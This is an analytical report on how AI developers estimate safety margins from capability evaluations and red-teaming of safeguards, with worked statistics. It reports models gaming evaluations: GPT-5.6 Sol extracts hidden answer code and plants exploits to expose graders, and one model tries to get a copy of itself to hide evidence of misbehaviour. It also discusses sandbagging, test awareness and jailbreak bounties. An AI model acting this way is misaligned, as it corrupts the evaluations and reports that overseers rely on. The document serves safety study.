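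Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. They estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The margin depends heavily on whether the middle or the top of that range is used. The table assumes that 10% of novices succeed without help and uses Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for illustration, although Anthropic set that limit for a different trial.

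| | Central value | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a model ÷ success without | 1.42 | 2.62 |
| Success rate with a model | 14.2% | 26.2% |
| Added successes per 100 novices | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| Limit of 2.8 ÷ uplift | 2.0 | 1.07 |

At the central value, the uplift would have to double to reach the limit. At the upper end, it would have to rise by only another 7%, and models would already be producing almost four times as many extra successes as at the central value. If the limit were 2 instead of 2.8, the central value would still support release, but the upper end would count against it.

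A developer that uses the upper end has allowed for little besides chance variation in the trial. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants used models from mid-2025. They warn that the results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

### The elicitation gap

One reason for that warning is that participants had to work out for themselves how to get help from the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. For the cloning task, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate what models can do for untrained novices, while their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. If the models lacked the ability, the margin lasts until a better model appears, but if the users lacked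 the skill, it can disappear as people learn, even with the same model.

When a test has no human participants, the evaluators themselves try to draw out the model's best performance. Anthropic used versions of its models without refusal training where it had them, let them reason at length, gave them search and specialist tools, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. However, the finished models did better on one of the virology tasks than the versions without refusal training, so removing safeguards is not a reliable way to find a model's best performance.

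METR's time-horizon estimates show how much the set-up can matter. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, using METR's own scaffold. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it estimated less than an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. An evaluator who had used only the Codex scaffold would have overstated the margin by a factor of more than 2.7.

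METR also gave the model a large budget of text and saw only modest gains beyond about a sixth of it. This levelling off suggests that more of the same effort would not help much, though a new technique still might. To account for such techniques, METR relied on, but did not verify, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

### A stated distance and what it had to absorb

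The same evaluation is unusual because METR explained how far the model could improve before the conclusion would be in doubt. METR was concerned about models speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold and about "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people. Either capability could cause harm before a public release, so METR assessed the models that OpenAI might build over the next six months as well as the one it had tested.

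METR estimated many plausible combinations of the model's current horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's models. It counted growth from 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results as its worst case, a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because there are other ways to extrapolate, it also considered a bound of 20 hours, which it still judged too low for either danger.

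| From | To | Factor | What the distance absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min, measured | 13 h 25 min, worst case | 5.0 | measurement error, six months of growth, a 60-day internal lead |
| 13 h 25 min, worst case | 20 h, bound | 1.5 | other ways of extrapolating |
| 20 h, bound | the dangerous level | not stated | not stated |

The first two factors multiply to about 7.4. METR had no number for the dangerous level, so the full margin was larger than 7.4 by an unknown amount. METR thought 20 hours was safe because models do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. It mentions agents that solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

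METR's projection explicitly assumed no breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in compute, though METR said it could not rule out either. The factor of 7.4 allowed only for ordinary progress, so a developer could not also count it as protection against a sudden jump.

### When the scoring rule outweighs the buffer

Models sometimes get a task marked as a success by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. METR counts such runs as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found 14 among 385 runs, and counting them as successes would have raised the horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Also removing seven faulty tasks raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. But if METR's worst case grew in the same proportion, it would be about 26 hours, above the 20-hour bound.

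The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its usual set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | 20 hours ÷ estimate |
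|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.3 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated | less than 0.1 |

METR did not apply its 20-hour bound to this model and had since changed its set of tasks, so the last column only illustrates the scale of the problem. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A developer with a tenfold buffer could therefore be inside that buffer or far outside it, depending on how the evaluator scored the same runs.

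None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. A developer that wanted to be conservative would count cheating as success, but the result is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

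METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. The conclusion may be sound, but the margin then depends mostly on the comparison with other models and very little on the time horizon.

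### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then be too low, and the apparent margin too large. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could identify METR's tasks fairly easily. METR examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, using an automated monitor for some and human review for others, and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. In an earlier check, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it can miss sandbagging even when the evidence is in the text.

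METR put more weight on agreement with other evidence. The score was consistent with the trend, other benchmarks and the gains OpenAI expected from the extra compute. A much stronger model could produce the same results by deliberately underperforming, but it would have to underperform by about the right amount on every test. METR considered the model too unreliable on long tasks for such sophisticated deception. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so a developer can't assume it still holds for the next release.

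GPT-5.6 Sol gave more cause for concern. METR observed that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR added that it might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

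A larger buffer is a poor remedy for a model deliberately holding back during evaluations. Evaluators can roughly estimate the elicitation gap by watching how much scores rise as their methods improve, but they have no similar way to estimate how much a model is holding back, so they have no basis for choosing a factor. According to METR, evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check whether models are simply getting better at avoiding the developer's monitoring, and an ordinary test before release can't provide that access.

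### Crossing a buffer within one release

Even an accurate score describes only the model tested. Critics of fixed buffers argue that the next model may use up the whole buffer at once. For example, Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, twice that of the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That increase would have used up a twofold buffer based on the earlier model.

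The measurement was too noisy to show how large the jump was, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Estimates also change when evaluators change the test. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it attributed the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise. A developer could therefore appear to use up or regain a buffer without any change in its model.

There is also evidence that progress has sped up. METR spent almost three months inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. A buffer sized for six months of growth at the old rate would last about three months at double the rate and two at triple. Anthropic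 removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Developers have responded mainly by acting before a model reaches the limit, as Anthropic did with its precautionary protections for Opus 4. They then don't need to know exactly when a model crosses the limit, provided that the stronger protections are ready and work. Testing more often also helps, but only between releases, because it can't split a single large jump in capability into smaller ones.

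METR projected capability growth forward, as in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its previous evaluation, of GPT-5, had covered further development only up to a certain gain in capability. METR later recognised that this was circular, because any larger gain was outside the assessment by definition, and decided to state its forecasts in calendar time or compute. A dated forecast can be checked against later models. METR's worst-case forecast for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, was below that if cheating counted as failure, but well above it under either of the other two rules for scoring cheating.

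Some critics think that such measures exaggerate the danger. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real research. He points out that OpenAI's own measure of the work its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, buffers based on benchmarks are more cautious than any developer has claimed. That extra caution may not last, because METR and others are trying to make their tests more like real work.

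A model's distance from a limit also depends on which limit the developer measures. In February 2026, Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 "far from" able to fully automate research. METR (2026) objected that this overlooked how AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A model can be close to Anthropic's second limit, a doubled rate of progress, while far from replacing every researcher.

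By the autumn, little or no margin remained before this second limit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On those figures, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one at the central estimate, which is less than a doubling, and to about 2.4 times at the upper end.

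## What can red teaming show about safeguard strength?

Most of the evidence that a developer's safeguards work comes from red teams. A red team may report how often its attacks succeed, how many hours a successful attack takes, or what share of harmful requests the model answers. To estimate a real attacker's chance of success from these figures, the developer has to make assumptions about who the attackers are and what they will try.

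### What the figures measure

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which accompanied Claude Opus 4, describes a public challenge in which Anthropic asked participants to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50 hours.

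Four out of 339 is 1.2%, but this figure applies to real attackers only if they are about as skilled and patient as the participants, seek answers that are about as hard to extract, and face the same safeguards. Anthropic cautions against assuming any of this. The classifiers it later deployed were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been weaker. Some answers are also easier to extract than others, and attackers were likely to adapt as classifiers became common.

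Automated tests measure the share of attacks that the safeguards block. Anthropic's new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks from earlier red teaming, up from 93.1% for its previous classifiers. But attackers do not choose attacks at random. Someone who finds one of the remaining 1.7% can keep using it, and may then get through nearly every time until the developer fixes the flaw.

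All these figures also depend on what counts as a success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare each answer with a rubric listing the topics a full answer would cover. An answer passed if it covered a set number of them. In the public challenge, passing answers scored on average about 69% as high as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic sees this as evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse, but acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they had passed. A developer therefore can't assume that 69% was the most they could have achieved.

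### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts and no successful ones, the developer can claim only that the success rate is below about 1%. Even a rate that low can be a problem, because many people may attack a widely used model. If each of 1,000 independent attackers has a 0.3% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

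| Clean independent attempts | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success among 1,000 attackers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a developer can't show that from the attempts alone. To keep the last column at 5%, it needs about 58 red-team attempts per expected attacker, all of them unsuccessful. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also help all the others by publishing or selling it.

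The bound only makes sense if one attempt in the test corresponds to one attacker's whole effort. A single attacker may send thousands of prompts, so 300 failed prompts could be less than one attacker's work. The time each attacker spends also matters. According to Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, and in over 3,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. If the 405 had worked independently, the bound would be 0.7%. But 3,000 hours is only about seven hours per person, while the quickest full success in the public challenge took 33 hours. The bound therefore applies to attackers who mostly give up after a day's work, not to those who spend months on a project, who worry Anthropic most.

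### Attempts by one team

Members of a red team share training, tools and ideas, and each tends to try variations on whatever nearly worked before. If one variation fails, the next is more likely to fail too, so it adds less information than an independent attempt would.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each person makes m attempts and the results of one person's attempts have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts are worth roughly:

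n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose ten people make 30 attempts each to break a safeguard, and all 300 fail. If each person's attempts are uncorrelated, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts are worth about 44 independent ones, and the bound is about 7%. If each person in effect repeats one idea 30 times, they are worth only ten, and the success rate could be as high as 26%. Even this assumes that the ten people think independently of each other. The correlation is hard to estimate when every attempt has failed, so if a developer reports only the total, readers can't tell which bound applies.

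### Forecasts from near misses

A count of safeguard failures leaves out how close each attempt came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails at first may work on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of producing the harmful output its elicitation probability.

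If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
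4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n would reach, where n is the number of prompts expected after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which understates the risk. A developer that relied on such a forecast would need a buffer of well over a factor of ten to cover its error.

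The forecasts also assume that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts. In the misuse experiments, a model wrote the test prompts without adapting them to the target's answers, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Their method can predict what happens when people try many more attacks only if the attacks are the same kind as those tested. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

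### Methods nobody tried

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, illustrates how much a large count can miss. The paper compares four versions of the company's classifiers, using bounties to attract attackers. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

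| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

No participant answered all eight questions on the two-stage system. If the 569,000 attempts were independent, the 3/n bound would put the success rate below about 1 in 190,000. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The count was accurate only for the methods that bounty participants used, which excluded any they lacked the skill or tools to try.

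The last-generation design had also held up well in earlier tests before Cunningham and colleagues found two further classes of attack that got past it. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which it describes as effective against the best-defended systems. Developers could not have allowed for this technique by counting earlier failures by hand.

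An outsider would learn more from a list of the methods red teamers tried than from the total number. The easy flaws may be running out if several people independently find the same one, but many more probably remain if every flaw found is different.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards can stop attacks they were not trained on. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic reports a smaller benefit against attacks unlike those in the training data.

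### Comparing systems by their failures

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the strongest of the four. The trend in the table supports this, but there are too few failures to be sure. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time, so the figures can't show which of the two newest systems is stronger. The attempts are also correlated, which further weakens both comparisons.

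Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounty programme for the two newer systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with rubrics. A thousand attempts under the new rules were probably a stronger test than a thousand under the old ones. If so, the newer systems did better than their rates suggest, but nobody can tell by how much.

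The time needed to find a flaw does not establish which of the four systems is strongest. The production system had the longest minimum time, at 30 hours, but testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in it, so this was also its average. The two-stage system's average was slightly higher, at 33 hours. The only attack that got answers to all eight questions from the single-classifier system took 100 hours.

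A bounty is also an offer to buy jailbreaks, so what it can show depends partly on how much it pays. In 2025, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 and calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. If few people claim a bounty, good jailbreaks may be hard to find, or the people who find them may be able to sell them for more elsewhere. Anthropic therefore watches black markets for signs that its rewards are too low.

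### How expert effort has changed

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

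The improvement is real, but the factor of 40 comes from comparing different kinds of work. The experts applied an already public weakness to the first system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. If someone publishes that jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw, the next attacker may also need only minutes. A developer that claims a 40-fold stronger safeguard therefore also has to show that it finds and fixes published jailbreaks quickly.

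Xander Davies of AISI, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It varies widely even among recent models:

| Comparison | Harder target | Easier target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 30 |
| Latest models from different developers | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes | 10 |

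A developer can't use a red-teaming result for biology to support a claim about cyberattacks, and it can't rely on a competitor's result. Nor can it assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes gains in robustness mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

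AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It reports that the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, whereas most of the jailbreaks Anthropic describes made answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult science questions to measure this loss for two attacks. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, compared with 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. A developer that counts poorer answers as part of its safety margin should base the figure on the attack that reduces answer quality least, because serious attackers will look for that one.

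### Giving the red team an advantage

Real attackers may spend far longer on a model than a red team can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind could compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards' thresholds to make the system easier to attack. The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

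Giving a red team full knowledge of the safeguards is a conservative assumption only if this advantage outweighs any advantages real attackers have over the red team. Suppose a red team with full knowledge needs 50 hours to defeat the safeguards. If that knowledge made it ten times faster, an equally skilled attacker without it would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If the knowledge made it only 1.5 times faster, the attacker would need 75 hours, or just under two weeks. Without measuring the speedup, the developer can't say which of these margins it has.

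A developer could measure the factor by having two comparable red teams attack the same safeguard and giving only one of them the advantage. The Anthropic and AISI tests described above did not do this, though some came close. The experts who broke the two-stage system had more skill and better tools than the bounty participants who failed, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report the times needed to calculate a factor from this difference. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader showed participants how good their answers were, which a real attacker would not know. The successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on one question. The grader evidently helped, but there was no comparison group to show how much longer they would have taken without it.

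Loosened thresholds should be easier to calibrate, because a developer can set a classifier at several levels, time attacks at each, and see how quickly the required effort grows as the setting approaches the one it will deploy. Shah and colleagues say more research is still needed to relate an attack's difficulty to overall risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents Clymer and colleagues' uplift estimate as one way to link safeguard tests to release decisions.

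Anthropic did test one related question, whether a jailbreak found by an expert helps a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, within statistical error, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

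Counting the expert's success with that jailbreak as a complete failure of the safeguards would have been very cautious. But the trial had only eight people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally unhelpful. The jailbreaks AISI found produced answers close to an unguarded model's, so they would probably have helped a novice more.

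## How are the factors combined into one risk estimate?

Capability tests produce scores and red teaming produces a number of hours, but the threshold is often an amount of harm. To claim a margin against such a threshold, a developer has to convert the scores and hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues describe one way to do the whole conversion for their hypothetical developer. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

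In this method, the developer estimates how much extra time an attacker needs to get around the safeguards, and then how many attackers would keep trying for that long. The developer does not multiply the risk by the share of attacks that get through.

### Measuring the delay

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack. They keep the requests from the team building the safeguards, so the team can't fit the safeguards to the test. In the main evaluation, red-teamers try to get the model to answer the requests. They can reword a request, split it up, or start with the ones that look easiest. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and tells the red-teamer the grade. The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests answered against time spent.

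Some of these rules make the test easier than a real attack. Real attackers need answers in a useful order, and nobody tells them whether an answer is right. Clymer and colleagues describe three versions of the grading rule. In the most realistic one, red-teamers don't know the right answer and are penalized heavily for each wrong submission. In the version the paper adopts, they can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty. In the most cautious one, they know the right answer in advance and only have to get the model to produce it. A developer that tested the same safeguards under two of these versions could measure how many fewer hours red-teamers need under the more cautious one.

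The developer tests account bans separately. If it banned red-teamers during the main evaluation, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would vary more. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The developer bases the penalty on a second red team's attempts to get past its identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

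The penalty for bans can make up a large part of the total. Suppose a red-teamer gets 40 requests answered in 50 hours and would have been banned three times. If a new account takes 20 hours to obtain, the developer records 110 hours, 60 of them for replacing accounts. If a criminal can buy a stolen account in one hour, the right figure is 53 hours. More than half of the 110 hours therefore depends on the experts' judgement about illegal methods.

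The evaluation also has to adjust for patching. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update, but a real attacker, busy with other work, might be able to use only a few answers a day. During the evaluation, the developer therefore also patches after every three answered requests. This makes the tested safeguards stronger than the deployed ones, so the result is cautious only if attackers can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If an attacker could use 30, one jailbreak might provide them all in deployment, but the test would count only three.

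Finally, the developer merges the curves and extends them to the longer periods attackers might spend. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult and recommend that red-teaming continue for as long as the model is deployed.

### Converting the delay into harm

Experts on the threat estimate four things:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the expected harm from a successful attempt
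- f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t.

The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who give up at different times. Only p(t) changes from one scenario to another. The experts estimate it directly for a world without the model, and they use capability tests, which can include uplift trials, to estimate it for the unprotected model. The developer then finds the curve for the safeguarded model by shifting the unprotected model's curve to later times:

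p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the rate at which a novice makes them with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice makes 90 requests a month with the unprotected model. If getting 90 requests past the safeguards takes another month of work, the novice has the same chance of success after two months as after one month with the unprotected model.

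The developer calculates uplift by subtracting the expected harm without the model from the expected harm with the safeguarded model. To estimate the harm without the model, the developer has to use the success curve for a world where the model doesn't exist. If the developer mistakenly used the unprotected model's curve instead, any safeguard that worked would make the uplift negative.

### A worked example

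A hypothetical example shows how the margin depends on the delay. Ten attackers each make one attempt a year, and each success does 1 unit of harm. Six attackers spend one month on their attempt, three spend four months and one spends nine months, an average of 2.7 months. Each month of effort raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points without AI and by 0.8 percentage points with the unprotected model. The threshold is an uplift of 0.1 units of harm a year.

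Because the chance of success rises in proportion to time, the developer needs to know only the average effort to calculate the harm. Without AI, the harm is 10 × 1 × 2.7 × 0.2%, or 0.054 units a year. If safeguards double the time an attack takes, the chance of success per month halves from 0.8% to 0.4%.

| | No AI | Unprotected model | Safeguards double the time | Safeguards add half as much time |
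|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per month of effort | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.53% |
| Expected harm per year | 0.054 | 0.216 | 0.108 | 0.144 |
| Uplift | – | 0.162 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| Threshold ÷ uplift | – | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With the longer delay, the developer has a margin of 1.9. If the red team was slower than real attackers and the true delay is half as long, the margin is only 1.1. The safeguards have to add about 40% to the attackers' time to keep the uplift at the threshold, so a developer that measured an added 100% could have overestimated the delay by a factor of about 2.5 before the risk became unacceptable. The margin is 1.9 when measured in harm and 2.5 when measured in added time, so a developer has to say which one it is reporting.

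Using a blocking rate here would overstate the margin, because attackers can try again after a failure. Suppose the same safeguards stop 98% of the attacks in an automated test. A developer that multiplied the unprotected model's uplift of 0.162 by the remaining 2% would claim an uplift of about 0.003 and a margin of 31. But in the example, the safeguards delay attackers enough to prevent two-thirds of the added harm, which leaves a third of it rather than 2%.

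The protection from a given delay also depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose that success takes at least three months of work with the unprotected model and six with safeguards. Four of the ten attackers would work for at least three months, but only one would work for six, so the safeguards stop three of them. If success instead takes at least four and a half months without safeguards and nine with them, only the most persistent attacker succeeds in either case. The safeguards then stop nobody, even though the red team would report the same doubling of time.

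### Six simplifying assumptions

The uplift model depends on six assumptions:

1. A novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. AI affects the risk only by changing the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with the unprotected model.
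6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing significant from more.

Clymer and colleagues propose making these assumptions conservative, which is harder for some assumptions than for others. The second and fourth together rule out the possibility that a helpful model encourages more people to try. If the safeguarded model in the worked example increased the number of attempts from 10 to 15 a year, the harm with the model would be 0.162 units and the uplift would be 0.108, above the threshold.

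Setting the number of attempts at 15 from the start would not be cautious enough. The formula also uses that higher number for the world without AI, so the uplift would be only 0.081. The developer would have to assume 20 attempts a year in both worlds to get the right answer.

The sixth assumption is cautious in the patching rule, where the recommended upper bound on daily requests lets the red team collect more answers before each patch. But if the developer also uses that number for Q in the formula and leaves the unprotected model's success curve unchanged, a higher number makes the estimate less cautious. It means that an attacker has to get more requests past the safeguards to make the same progress, so the estimated delay gets longer.

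Suppose every request takes the same time to get past the safeguards and the developer doubles Q to be safe. The estimated delay also doubles, so an attack appears to take three times as long as with the unprotected model, rather than twice as long. In the worked example, the uplift falls from 0.054 to 0.018, and the apparent margin rises from 1.9 to 5.6. But with a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends most of the time finding the jailbreak, so Q makes little difference.

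If the fifth assumption is wrong, the delay could be shorter or longer than estimated. It would be shorter if attackers could get some answers from other sources without jailbreaking, and longer if they needed answers that are harder to extract than the ones the red team chose to start with.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The margin calculated at release holds only while the safeguards keep working. The hypothetical developer therefore continues testing after release and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

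Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case to check whether a one-month response is fast enough. Attackers start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue faster. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response leaves two months to spare.

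The lag exists because attacks take time to complete. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers or change when they start. The three-month and one-month figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary. They warn that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days.

The same calculation for the worked example gives less time. The threshold is 0.1 units above the harm without AI, so the developer must act before yearly harm reaches 0.154. After the jailbreak appears, each month of work adds 0.8% to an attacker's chance of success instead of 0.4%. The six attackers who spend one month on an attempt can gain at most one month at the higher rate, while the other four continue to gain. If each success counts when the attempt ends, the yearly rate of harm s months after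 the jailbreak, for s from one to four, is:

0.108 + 0.4% × (6 + 4s)

This reaches the threshold of 0.154 after about six weeks, so the developer has only about 12 days to spare. If the safeguards had added half as much time, harm would start closer to the threshold, at 0.144, and cross it after about 11 days, which is less than half the time the developer needs to respond.

### The evidence that each step is cautious

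The safety case has to show that the method doesn't underestimate the risk at any step. Clymer and colleagues list the evidence the hypothetical developer would offer.

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger in effect than the deployed ones | only the patching schedule differs, and experts judge that attackers can't use more than three answers a day |
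| Red-teamers are more capable than novices on average | the developer hires them for their skill, pays them large sums for success and gives them at least the same resources |
| The model behaves as it will after release | the deployment differs little from the test, and experts consider deliberate deception by the model unlikely to matter |
| The estimate does not overstate the delay from bans | a skilled second red team, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods |
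| The uplift model does not understate current risk | expert assessment |
| The simulation does not understate the risk after a failure | expert assessment |

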